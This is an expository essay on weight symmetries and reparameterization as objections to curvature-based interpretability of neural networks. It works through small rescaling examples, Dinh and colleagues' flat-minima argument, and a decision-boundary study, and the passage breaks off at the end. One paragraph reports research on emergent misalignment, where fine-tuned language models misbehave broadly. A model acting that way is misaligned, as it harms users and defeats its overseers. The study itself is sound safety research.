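# Weight symmetries and reparameterization as objections to curvature-based interpretability of neural networks

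## How loss curvature is used to explain a network, and what the objection says

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Some of this research looks for the network's working parts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One way to find these parts is to use curvature, which measures how sharply the network's error rises when the weights move in a given direction. A weight symmetry is a transformation that changes the weights but leaves the output the same for every input. Common architectures have many such symmetries, many of which change the curvature. Curvature-based methods can therefore find different parts in two networks that give the same output for every input, so it is unclear whether the parts reflect what the network computes or only an arbitrary choice of weights.

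### Curvature on a loss surface

A network is a function $f_\theta(x)$ of an input $x$, where $\theta$ lists all its parameters: the weights on its connections and some constant offsets called biases. The loss $L(\theta)$ is one number for how badly the network does on a set of examples. It helps to picture the loss as a height above the space of all parameter settings. The gradient $\nabla L$, the list of first derivatives, points up the steepest slope, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. A point where the gradient is zero is a critical point. Minima are critical points, and near one a small step $v$ changes the loss only at second order:

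$$L(\theta+v)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\, v^\top H v .$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a unit vector $v$, the curvature of the loss in the direction of $v$ is $v^\top H v$.

An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction that $H$ only scales, $Hv=\lambda v$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature along it. With only two weights, the loss surface near a minimum looks like an oval bowl whose axes are the eigenvectors. These axes need not line up with single weights. For example, the steep axis may be $(1,1)$, so that the loss rises fastest when both weights increase together, and the shallow axis $(1,-1)$. If an eigenvalue is zero, the bowl becomes a trough, and a small step along its floor leaves the loss unchanged to second order.

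This picture depends on a choice of metric, which is a rule for measuring the lengths and angles of changes to the weights. We need one to identify the oval's perpendicular axes and to measure steepness, which is rise per unit of distance. The default metric gives every weight its own perpendicular axis and the same unit of length, and most papers use it without comment.

Much applied work replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, the average outer product of gradients of the log-likelihood, with labels drawn from the model:

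$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\big].$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to label $y$, and $v^\top F v$ measures how fast those probabilities change as the weights move along $v$. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, $F$ equals $H$ at a minimum where the model fits the data distribution. Elsewhere they differ, because the Hessian also includes terms from the remaining errors and curvature from any penalty on the weights. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, analyze a four-parameter model in which a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the squared weights gives curvature $2\beta$ to a direction where the Fisher matrix is zero because the function does not change.

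For a model with a billion parameters, either matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody computes it in full. The usual shortcut is K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher block for one weight matrix as the Kronecker product (all pairwise products of entries) of an input-activation matrix $A$ and an output-gradient matrix $G$.

### From broad basins to learned features

A clear early statement of the idea that eigenvectors correspond to learned features comes from McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*. They wanted to know why some minima are broad and others narrow, since gradient descent probably finds broad ones more easily and broad ones may generalise better. They take a network with a single output, trained to a perfect fit. With $\ell$ for the loss on one example, the chain rule gives

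$$H_{jk}=\sum_x\Big[\ell''\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_k}+\ell'\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_k}\Big].$$

When the fit is perfect, $\ell'$ is zero on every example, so the second term drops out. If $\ell''$ is constant, as it is for squared error, the remaining term is a matrix of inner products. Each entry is the product of the output's derivatives with respect to two parameters, summed over the training data.

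Their example is $f(x)=\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2\cos x$. They treat its derivatives with respect to the parameters, $1$, $x$ and $\cos x$, as the network's features. The Hessian measures how large these features are on the data and how much they overlap. Each of its eigenvectors defines a combination of features. These combinations do not overlap with one another, and the eigenvalues are their sizes. A zero eigenvalue means the network has fewer independent features than parameters.

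In the comments under the post, a reader pointed out that real networks have many outputs, so the second derivative of the loss is a matrix between the factors and can't be moved out in front. This calls only for a correction to the algebra, and the reader later played it down. The reader's more serious objection was that the example is linear in its parameters, and that "feature" seems to have come to mean nothing more than an entry of the derivative $\partial f/\partial\theta$. Bushnaq replied that a feature was a function from the input to the activations of some neurons, and called the mathematics only "a suggestive hint" that this notion of independence was the right one. The objection matters here because $\partial f/\partial\theta$ depends on which parameters the network has and on their scale, so features defined through it do too.

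*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) made a broader case for looking for mechanisms in the weights. Gradient descent stores whatever a network learns in one parameter vector, so it is natural to look for mechanisms as vectors in the same space. Together, such vectors can cover everything the network does, and they allow for mechanisms with more than one dimension. The paper's method uses attributions rather than eigenvectors. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) applied curvature itself to language models and used K-FAC to edit their weights.

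More recent work uses curvature as evidence about a model's dispositions. Some language models misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, a tendency called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) builds an eight-dimensional subspace of weight changes from the updates of published models with this tendency, and measures how a behavioural loss rises along it. The loss grows as distance to the power 2.001, as at an ordinary quadratic minimum, compared with 2.002 for a matched random subspace. The summed curvature is 6.92 times that of the random subspace and is concentrated in fewer effective directions (3.55 against 7.12). If the disposition were free to move, the loss should instead be unusually flat in this subspace.

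### Ranking, grouping and counting

Three separate claims recur in this work. The ranking claim is that directions with larger eigenvalues matter more to the network. The grouping claim is that the weights with large entries in an eigenvector work together as one mechanism, so that the eigenvector's direction, or a subspace spanned by several eigenvectors, is a curvature-defined parameter group. The counting claim is that the number of zero eigenvalues is the number of degrees of freedom the network does not use.

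Counting has the best mathematical support. Ersoy and colleagues describe a task as a list of requirements $c_i(\theta)=\eta_i$, where each $c_i$ depends only on the function that the network computes. Suppose the network meets the first $k$ requirements exactly, and the next one as well. Adding that next requirement to the error changes the Hessian from $H_k$ to

$$H_{k+1}=H_k+uu^\top,\qquad u=\nabla c_{k+1}.$$

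If $u$ is independent of the earlier gradients, the ranks of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix each rise by exactly one, so the additional thing to learn adds one curved direction to the loss.

This result supports grouping much less, because adding the new term can rotate the positive eigenvectors unless the gradients of the requirements are orthogonal. A feature adds one to the number of curved directions without corresponding to any particular eigenvector, even before considering symmetry.

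The word "unused" in the counting claim can be misleading. In the four-parameter model, each coefficient is a product $a_ib_i$. With both features imposed, two eigenvalues are positive and two are zero. The two zeros arise because $a_i$ can be scaled up and $b_i$ scaled down without changing their product. No further task could use that freedom, because this rescaling doesn't change the function.

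### The symmetries of common architectures

A weight symmetry is a map $T$ from parameter space to itself with $f_{T(\theta)}(x)=f_\theta(x)$ for every input $x$. The orbit of $\theta$ under a group of symmetries is the set of weight settings reachable from $\theta$ by symmetries in that group. The table lists the symmetries most relevant here. Its formulas come from the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) and, for gated blocks, from *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026).

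| Symmetry | Change of weights | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of hidden units | $W_1\to PW_1,\quad W_2\to W_2P^{-1}$ | The next layer sums over the units in any order |
| Positive rescaling of a ReLU unit | $w_{\text{in}}\to c\,w_{\text{in}},\quad w_{\text{out}}\to w_{\text{out}}/c,\quad c>0$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ |
| Up-down rescaling in a gated MLP | $w_{\text{up}}\to c\,w_{\text{up}},\quad w_{\text{down}}\to w_{\text{down}}/c$ | The up-projection enters linearly; the gate stays fixed |
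| Query-key mixing in an attention head | $W_Q\to W_Qg^{-1},\quad W_K\to W_Kg^\top$ | The scores depend only on $W_QW_K^\top$ |
| Value-output mixing in an attention head | $W_V\to W_Vg^{-1},\quad W_O\to gW_O$ | The head's contribution depends only on $W_VW_O$ |

$P$ is a permutation matrix and $g$ is any invertible matrix. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A gated MLP, the feed-forward block of Llama-style language models, multiplies the output of an "up" matrix by a gate, then applies a "down" matrix to the product. An attention head uses its query and key matrices to compare positions in a text, and its value and output matrices to move information between them. If a layer has biases, they have to change along with the weights.

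The mixing symmetries are by far the largest. If a head's query and key matrices each have 64 columns and full rank, $g$ has $64^2=4{,}096$ free entries, so the query-key pair alone has 4,096 directions along which the function does not change. Kim notes that rotary position embedding, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys, restricts the query-key rotations but still permits a scalar rescaling of the whole head. Rotary embedding does not affect the value-output symmetry.

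The table is also incomplete. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a shift symmetry, in which adding the same constant to every score that enters a softmax leaves the output probabilities unchanged. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries that neither permutation nor rescaling explains. The simplest case, which Zhao and colleagues take from earlier work, is the single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax+b)$. The settings $(a,b)=(0,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ both give the zero function, but no rescaling connects them. An orbit can therefore be smaller than the full set of weights that compute a given function.

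### Another point, or other coordinates

Papers, including Kim's, often call all of this "reparameterization". Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish weight symmetries from reparameterizations. A weight symmetry maps $\theta$ to a different point $T(\theta)$ in the same parameter space, where the same loss function $L$ has the same value. A reparameterization is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates $\psi=\varphi(\theta)$ into a second parameter space, with a second loss function $\hat L(\psi)=L(\varphi^{-1}(\psi))$. It describes the same network with different numbers; a standard example is writing a variance as its logarithm.

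Whether the objection concerns a change of coordinates or a weight symmetry affects what counts as a remedy. When the coordinates change, the metric can change with them, and Kristiadi and colleagues show that the eigenvalues then stay the same. A weight symmetry relates two points in the same space, with no second set of coordinates, and the default metric applies to both points. The paper leaves invariance under symmetries to future work, so its result does not by itself answer the objection about equivalent weights.

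### The congruence rule

The algebra is nonetheless the same for a linear symmetry as for a linear change of coordinates. Let $T$ be an invertible matrix with $L(T\theta)=L(\theta)$ for all $\theta$. Differentiating once gives $T^\top\nabla L(T\theta)=\nabla L(\theta)$. Differentiating again gives $T^\top H(T\theta)\,T=H(\theta)$. With $B=T^{-1}$, this becomes

$$H(T\theta)=B^\top H(\theta)\,B .$$

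This transformation is called congruence. The Fisher matrix transforms the same way, because it consists of products of gradients and each gradient is multiplied by $B^\top$. The rule holds everywhere on the surface, not only at minima.

If a step $v$ at the old point corresponds to the step $Tv$ at the new one, both steps change the loss by the same amount. But their lengths can differ, and the angle between two steps at the old point can differ from the angle between the corresponding steps at the new one. In terms of $v$, the eigenvector equation at the new point is $Hv=\lambda\,T^\top T\,v$, so the symmetry has in effect replaced the default metric with $T^\top T$.

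The effect on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors depends on the map $T$. If $T$ is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, then $T^\top T$ is the identity, so the eigenvalues stay the same and each eigenvector $v$ becomes $Tv$. Permutations are orthogonal, and so are rotations inside an attention head. Other linear maps generally change both the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors, but there are exceptions. For example, in a fully normalised network, where $L(c\theta)=L(\theta)$, multiplying all the weights by $c$ divides every eigenvalue by $c^2$ and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The softmax shift changes neither, because adding a constant to the weights doesn't affect the derivatives.

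By Sylvester's law of inertia, congruence by any invertible matrix preserves the rank of $H$ and the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. This holds because $T$ maps steps along which the loss curves upward to steps along which it still curves upward, and an invertible map preserves the dimension of a subspace.

A small calculation shows how far an eigenvector can go. Let the output be $\theta_1\phi_1(x)+\theta_2\phi_2(x)$, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are two ReLU units. Suppose that the sums over the data of $\phi_1^2$, $\phi_1\phi_2$ and $\phi_2^2$ are 2, 1 and 2. Now double the weights into the first unit and halve $\theta_1$. The function is the same, but the Hessian block for the two outgoing weights goes from

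$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}8&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rescaling changes the eigenvalues from 3 and 1 to about 8.6 and 1.4, both still positive. Before the rescaling, the top eigenvector combined $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ in equal parts. Under McDougall and colleagues' interpretation, that mixture was the block's largest feature. After the rescaling, the largest feature has about 6.6 parts of the original $\phi_1$ to one part of $\phi_2$.

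The same distinction applies to the persona measurements. A growth exponent of 2 at a minimum of the loss means that the curvature along a direction is positive, and a linear symmetry cannot change that if the direction is transformed with the weights. The ratio of 6.92 compares curvature per unit of length, so the symmetry can change it even then.

Nonlinear changes of coordinates bring in one more term. With $\theta$ written as a function of $\psi$,

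$$\frac{\partial^2\hat L}{\partial\psi_i\,\partial\psi_j}=\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial\theta_k}{\partial\psi_i}H_{kl}\frac{\partial\theta_l}{\partial\psi_j}+\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}\,\frac{\partial^2\theta_k}{\partial\psi_i\,\partial\psi_j}.$$

The second sum contains the gradient, so it vanishes at a critical point and congruence holds there. Elsewhere, reparameterization can change even the signs of the curvature. For example, the loss $L=\theta$ has a second derivative of zero, but with $\psi$ positive, substituting $\theta=\psi^2$ changes it to 2 and substituting $\theta=-\psi^2$ changes it to $-2$. A network whose training stopped before reaching a minimum can have this problem. The Fisher matrix doesn't, because it contains only first derivatives.

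### The objection in premises

Dinh and colleagues raised a version of the objection in 2017 against using the flatness of a minimum to explain generalisation. The objection can also be made against parameter groups defined by curvature.

1. People offer a curvature-based explanation as an account of what a network computes, so two weight settings that compute the same function should receive the same explanation.
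2. The symmetries of common architectures supply many other weight settings with the same function.
3. Some of these symmetries change the eigenvectors or eigenvalues by more than a relabelling of units.
4. Neither the function nor any stated convention picks out one setting on the orbit as the one to analyse.
5. Therefore the groups and their ranking are not canonical: the function and the stated conventions do not fix them.

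Kim makes the same argument about gradient norms, which people use to decide which parts of a network to prune, and concludes that such scores are "not properties of the learned function at all". The argument does not apply to gradients with respect to the input, because they depend only on the function.

The demand that equivalent weights receive the same explanation is open to question, because a researcher may want to know how one particular set of weights does the job. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* starts from the weight vector that gradient descent produced. The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) has a reply, aimed at the habit of interpreting single units. It argues that if unit 37 represents a grandmother's face, but equivalent networks exist in which no single unit does, the tidy result was luck. The reply seems right if the finding is supposed to apply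 to other networks, and weaker if it only describes one set of weights.

Premise 2 follows from algebra and is hard to dispute. Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the symmetry. It is true of rescaling but false of permutations taken one at a time, which only relabel units. Premise 3 also does not undermine the counting claim, because applying a linear symmetry does not change the number of zero eigenvalues.

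Most attempted repairs target premise 4. Some add a convention for choosing one parameter setting from each orbit, or a metric that changes suitably along the orbit. Others treat the whole orbit as a single point in what Han and colleagues call the quotient space. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) studies the set of parameter settings with nearly the same loss, rather than a single setting.

Training may itself supply part of a convention for choosing among equivalent weight settings. In a two-layer linear network, any invertible mixing of the hidden units preserves the function, but Ersoy and colleagues point out that only orthogonal mixings also preserve the sum of squared weights. A penalty on that sum therefore favours settings whose two layers are balanced, leaving only rotation undetermined. Rotation changes the eigenvectors but not the eigenvalues, so in that network the penalty could answer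 the objection to the ranking claim but not to the grouping claim.

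## Rescaling the units of a small network

The smallest network with a rescaling symmetry has two weights. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, so $f(x)=abx$. Suppose its task is to return the input unchanged, and the inputs have a mean square of 1. Half the mean squared error is then

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2 .$$

Omitting the ReLU keeps the derivatives short and preserves the rescaling symmetry. The loss is zero wherever $ab=1$. With both weights positive, these minima form one branch of a hyperbola, and rescaling moves the network along it.

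### One unit

The first derivatives are $b(ab-1)$ with respect to $a$ and $a(ab-1)$ with respect to $b$. Differentiating again gives

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 2ab-1\\ 2ab-1 & a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At a minimum the off-diagonal entry equals 1, which is also $ab$, so the matrix is the outer product of a single vector with itself:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b\\ a\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} b & a\end{pmatrix}.$$

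The eigenvectors of $H$ are $(b,a)$, with eigenvalue $a^2+b^2$, and $(a,-b)$, with eigenvalue 0.

The settings $(a,b)=(1,1)$, $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,10)$ all compute $f(x)=x$, but their top eigenvectors differ. At $(1,1)$ the top eigenvalue is 2 and its eigenvector is proportional to $(1,1)$, so the two weights count equally. At $(10,\,0.1)$ the top eigenvalue is 100.01 and its eigenvector is proportional to $(0.1,\,10)$. If we scale an eigenvector to length 1, the squares of its entries add up to 1, and we can treat each square as that weight's share. Here $b$'s share is 99.99%, because adding 0.01 to $b$ changes the product $ab$ by 0.1, while adding 0.01 to $a$ changes it by only 0.001. At $(0.1,\,10)$ the roles swap, and $a$ becomes the weight that seems to matter.

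The zero eigenvalue remains after rescaling, and its eigenvector still corresponds to the original flat direction. The rescaling that takes $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$ also takes the old flat direction $(1,-1)$ to $(10,-0.1)$, which is the flat direction at the new point. The top eigenvector does not map to the new top eigenvector. The same rescaling sends it to $(10,\,0.1)$, and the curvature per unit of length in that direction is only 0.04.

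*Product-Stability* (2026) studies the same model with any loss $l$ that depends only on the product. At a minimum of the loss, the sharpness is $l''$ times a multiplier, $a^2+b^2$, that depends on the particular pair of weights. Along the hyperbola $ab=1$, this multiplier is at least 2 and has no upper limit.

### Two units

With one unit, rescaling can only shift the eigenvector between the two weights of that unit. A second unit shows what happens to a group that spans several. Let

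$$f(x_1,x_2)=a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2,$$

with target $x_1+x_2$, so that both products should equal 1. The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. At a minimum the errors are zero, and the Hessian is the average outer product of the output's gradient, $g=(b_1x_1,\;a_1x_1,\;b_2x_2,\;a_2x_2)$. With all four weights at 1,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0.5&0.5\\1&1&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&1&1\\0.5&0.5&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

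The vector $(1,1,1,1)$ has eigenvalue 3, and $(1,1,-1,-1)$ has eigenvalue 1. The other two eigenvalues are zero, and each corresponds to rescaling one unit. The four weights have equal shares of the top eigenvector, a quarter each, so each unit has a half. The grouping claim implies that the two units form one mechanism that raises the response to both inputs at once.

Now rescale the second unit to $(a_2,b_2)=(4,\,0.25)$. Each unit still has one steep direction, $(b_i,a_i)$, and one flat direction. The flat directions contribute nothing, so it is enough to write the Hessian for unit-length steps along the two steep ones. With $s_i=a_i^2+b_i^2$, this is

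$$\begin{pmatrix}s_1&0.5\sqrt{s_1s_2}\\0.5\sqrt{s_1s_2}&s_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{which goes from}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to about}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&2.83\\2.83&16.06\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of the new matrix add up to its trace, 18.06, and multiply to its determinant, 24.09, so they are $(18.06\pm15.16)/2$, or about 16.6 and 1.45. The top eigenvector is about $(0.19,\,0.98)$, with squared entries 0.036 and 0.964.

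| | All weights 1 | Second unit at (4, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
| Eigenvalues | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 16.6, 1.45, 0, 0 |
| Share of top eigenvector on $a_1$ | 25% | 1.8% |
| Share on $b_1$ | 25% | 1.8% |
| Share on $a_2$ | 25% | 0.4% |
| Share on $b_2$ | 25% | 96.0% |

The apparent group has changed from four equal weights to, in effect, one weight, although the function has not changed. The new group is not just the old one written in new units, because a step along the old top eigenvector changes the responses to the two inputs equally, while a step along the new one changes the response to $x_2$ about 14.6 times as much as the response to $x_1$. If we carry the old top eigenvector over to the rescaled weights, its curvature per unit of length is 0.66, which is below either of the two positive eigenvalues.

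If the inputs were uncorrelated, the off-diagonal entries would be zero and each eigenvector would stay on its own unit however we scaled it, but the ranking could still change. For example, if $x_1$ has variance 2 and $x_2$ has variance 1, the eigenvalues are 4 for the first unit and 2 for the second. After the same rescaling they are 4 and 16.06, so the second unit now ranks first. Rescaling therefore preserves groups of units that do not overlap on the data, but it can change their order. Real networks rarely have hidden units that are exactly uncorrelated.

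### Normalising the spectrum, and splitting a unit

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) prove in *Rényi Sharpness* that looking only at the relative sizes of the eigenvalues removes the effect in one case. If every weight in a layer grows by the same factor and other layers compensate, all the eigenvalues of that layer's own Hessian change by one common factor, and dividing each eigenvalue by their sum cancels it. They note that the invariance holds only layer by layer.

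Normalising the eigenvalues by their sum also fails when the units of a layer scale by different factors. In the two-unit network, the Hessian for $b_1$ and $b_2$ alone has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5 before rescaling, a ratio of 3. Rescaling both units to $(4,\,0.25)$ changes the eigenvalues to 24 and 8, and the ratio is still 3. Rescaling only the second unit changes them to about 16.3 and 0.74, and the ratio becomes 22. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum doesn't correct this change because it leaves their ratio the same.

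The number of positive eigenvalues is more stable than the number of zeros, as splitting a unit shows. Take the one-unit network at $(1,1)$ and replace its unit with two copies, each with $a=1$ and half the original $b$, which leaves the output unchanged. The gradient of the output now has entries $0.5x$, $0.5x$, $x$ and $x$, so the eigenvalues are 2.5, 0, 0 and 0. There is still one positive eigenvalue, but the number of zeros has risen from one to three. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for such splits and tests it by training a network with three hidden units to imitate one with two. The trained network's nonzero eigenvalues matched the prediction to within 0.2%, and it had two additional flat directions.

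A split is not a weight symmetry in the sense used here, because it changes the number of weights. But it does limit the counting claim, since the number of zeros is comparable only between networks of the same shape.

Sareen and colleagues also see rescaling as useful because it works like a preconditioner, a change of scale that makes a long, narrow bowl rounder and so easier to descend. This helps most when the bowl's axes nearly line up with single weights. If the axes lie diagonally, rescaling individual weights may not make the bowl any rounder.

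### The argument about flat minima

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) introduced the rescaling argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They challenged the belief, which some researchers still hold, that a network generalises well (does well on data it hasn't seen) when training ends in a flat minimum. The evidence for this belief was that minima that generalised better tended to be flatter. Dinh and colleagues argued that the usual measures of flatness could not explain this, because rescaling the weights can make a minimum sharper at will without changing the network's predictions.

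Their construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units multiplies the whole first layer $\theta_1$ by $\alpha>0$ and divides the whole second layer $\theta_2$ by $\alpha$. The Hessian then changes by congruence:

$$H(\alpha\theta_1,\alpha^{-1}\theta_2)=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I&0\\0&\alpha I\end{pmatrix}H(\theta_1,\theta_2)\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I&0\\0&\alpha I\end{pmatrix}.$$

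At a minimum with a nonzero Hessian, at least one diagonal entry $\gamma$ is positive. If $\gamma$ belongs to a first-layer weight, rescaling changes it to $\gamma/\alpha^2$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so the largest eigenvalue also grows without limit. (If $\gamma$ belongs to a second-layer weight, the same happens as $\alpha$ grows.) So for any two minima, some rescaled copy of the better one is sharper than the worse one.

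The trace of the Hessian fails in the same way. The volume of the connected low-loss region around a minimum fails for a different reason. It is infinite for every minimum of such a network, so by this measure they are all equally flat. Dinh and colleagues could not find a counterexample in ordinary ReLU networks for another measure, the worst loss within a small random subspace around the minimum.

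In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) credit this paper with the first proof that symmetry implies sharp solutions, and extend the result to a much wider class of symmetries. Their condition covers mixing adjacent layers of a linear network with matrices that stretch, but excludes pure rotations because they do not change the eigenvalues.

The argument about generalisation does not automatically carry over to interpretability. How well a network generalises depends only on its function, so two equivalent weight settings generalise equally well, and a measure that differs between them must be wrong about at least one unless something else determines which setting to use. Nothing similar guarantees that equivalent weights should receive the same explanation. The 2017 theorems also concern the sizes of eigenvalues. The formula above covers eigenvectors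 too, but showing that a group can dissolve takes a calculation like the one for two units.

The flatness hypothesis still has support. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, find that sharpness paired with a measure of the model's complexity explains much of the difference in generalisation in many of their settings. Sharpness over larger perturbations often does much better than the classical version based on infinitesimal ones. To reduce the rescaling problem, they multiply row $i$ and column $i$ of the Hessian by the size of weight $i$, which amounts to choosing another metric. In the two-weight network, this gives a matrix of four ones at every minimum with positive weights, so the top eigenvalue is always 2, with eigenvector $(1,1)$. They note that other symmetries may still change such a measure.

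### Whether training reaches the rescaled weights

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum whose top eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots by more than the last. Training can therefore settle at $(10,\,0.1)$ only if the step size is below about 0.02, and at the rescaled two-unit network only if it is below about 0.12. Larger steps exclude the extreme parts of the orbit but leave a wide range of minima.

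The randomness of training may narrow this range much further. Xu and colleagues analyse linear networks of any depth trained by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. They assume noisy labels and a very small step size. Among equally good minima, training in their model favours those where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch, and these all have the same Hessian eigenvalues. For the two-weight network, their formula gives a sharpness of 2, and $(1,1)$ is the only minimum on the positive branch with that sharpness.

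If that result carried over to practical networks, it would supply a convention for the eigenvalues, but an odd one, because with several outputs the selected sharpness depends on how the label noise is spread among them. Equal noise leads to the flattest solution, and very unequal noise can lead to an arbitrarily sharp one, even when the function to learn is the same. In experiments by Xu and colleagues on nonlinear networks, including transformers, sharpness also rises as the noise becomes less equal. An eigenvalue fixed this way depends on the training data as well as the function, and rescaling the weights after training can still change it.

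### Rescaling a network whose eigenvectors have an interpretation

In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) claim that the top Hessian eigenvectors of trained classifiers encode the decision boundary, often with different eigenvectors for different sections. The decision boundary is the set of inputs to which a classifier assigns two classes equal probability and no third class a higher one. They then test this interpretation against the 2017 rescaling.

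To measure this, they take an input, compute the gradient of the loss with the network's own prediction as the label, and define the alignment as the cosine of the angle between this gradient and an eigenvector. In their simplest example, a two-layer ReLU network separates five points on a line into two classes, with a boundary of two points. The Hessian has two eigenvalues that are well separated from the rest. Gradients for inputs near the right-hand boundary point align almost perfectly with the first eigenvector, and the alignment jumps from $-1$ to 1 as the input crosses the boundary. Gradients near the left-hand point do the same with the second eigenvector. The pattern recurs on five simulated datasets in two dimensions, where they could plot the boundary and compute the Hessian exactly. The evidence from small real datasets is less direct.

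The same experiments include a case where flatness is misleading without any artificial rescaling. On data from three Gaussian clusters, normal training produced a simple boundary and a Hessian trace of 0.176. Starting from weights fitted to random labels produced a much more complicated boundary but a trace of only 0.003.

Sabanayagam and colleagues rescaled the weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network to sharpen the minimum while keeping every prediction identical. The spectrum changed, but the link between the top eigenvectors and the decision boundary remained. Some alignments changed sign and others changed value. The researchers write that the reason is unclear and suggest that the exact values may not be informative. They show the result in plots for one network and do not discuss how large the changes were.

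The two-unit network helps explain these changes. Alignment is a cosine, so it depends on the metric. With all weights at 1, the output gradient for the input $(1,-1)$ has an alignment of 0 with the top eigenvector. Rescaling the second unit changes this to about $-0.86$. The alignment for $(2,-1)$ goes from 0.32 to $-0.69$, while that for $(1,1)$ stays close to 1. Some sign changes mean nothing, because $v$ and $-v$ are both eigenvectors and software may return either. But here the alignments for $(2,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same sign before the rescaling and opposite signs after it, and no choice of sign for the eigenvector can undo that.

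Why, then, did the link to the boundary hold? A plausible reason lies in the loss. For a classifier with two classes, write $z(x)$ for the score that decides between them and $p(x)$ for the probability of the first class. Near a good fit, the Hessian is approximately

$$H\approx\sum_x p(x)\big(1-p(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta z(x)\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at the boundary, where $p=0.5$, and close to zero where the network is confident. Rescaling changes the gradients but not this factor, so inputs near the boundary still dominate the sum unless the rescaling is extreme. If the gradients along one section of the boundary are nearly parallel, they remain so after rescaling, and a single top eigenvector will point along them both before and after. If several sections contribute, the top eigenvectors together still cover their gradients, but each eigenvector may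 now combine gradients from sections that previously had separate eigenvectors.

In this test, the modest interpretation that the leading eigenvectors together respond to the decision boundary still holds after rescaling changes the numbers. The evidence is weaker for the claim that each eigenvector corresponds to its own section of the boundary. Even without rescaling, the top eigenvector covered almost the whole boundary in one network, while two eigenvectors divided it between them in another network with an equally wide margin.

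Rescaling also seems to undermine two other claims in the paper. The first is that the eigenvectors are ordered by margin, with the top one marking the section of the boundary where training points of different classes lie closest together. Rescaling can reorder the eigenvalues, as the example with uncorrelated units showed, so this order can't be a property of the function alone. The second claim concerns a new measure of generalisation, the fraction of eigenvectors whose average absolute alignment with the training gradients exceeds a small threshold. The paper says this measure is invariant under rescaling because the boundary is. Rescaling does leave the boundary unchanged, but it can change the cosines used to compute the measure. In the two-unit network, a large enough rescaling of one unit pushes the average alignment with the second eigenvector below any fixed threshold, and the number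 of eigenvectors counted drops from two to one.

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) offers a rival explanation for the large eigenvalues, tracing them to a nearby, more symmetric configuration of the network and its data. For $k$ Gaussian clusters, one eigenvalue at that configuration has $k-1$ independent eigenvectors, and it splits into $k-1$ separate large eigenvalues when the exact symmetry breaks. These symmetries belong to the Hessian and are mostly not weight symmetries. On this account, the number of large eigenvalues could match the number of boundary sections because of how the classes are arranged. But Sabanayagam and colleagues found more large eigenvalues when the same architecture learned a more complicated boundary on the same data, so the number of classes cannot fully explain the number of large eigenvalues. The two accounts may well be compatible.

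The interpretation that still held after rescaling links eigenvectors to regions of the input. It does not specify which weights make up each eigenvector, and the rescaling test did not compare those weights. Knowing them is essential when curvature is used to define a group of parameters, and they are what rescaling changes most in the two-unit network, where $b_2$ goes from a quarter of the top eigenvector to nearly all of it.

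## Permuted units and repeated eigenvalues

Rescaling changes how much of an eigenvector falls on each weight, but permuting hidden units only changes the order in which those shares appear. Let $P$ be the permutation matrix that moves every unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. Because $P^{-1}=P^\top$, the congruence rule becomes

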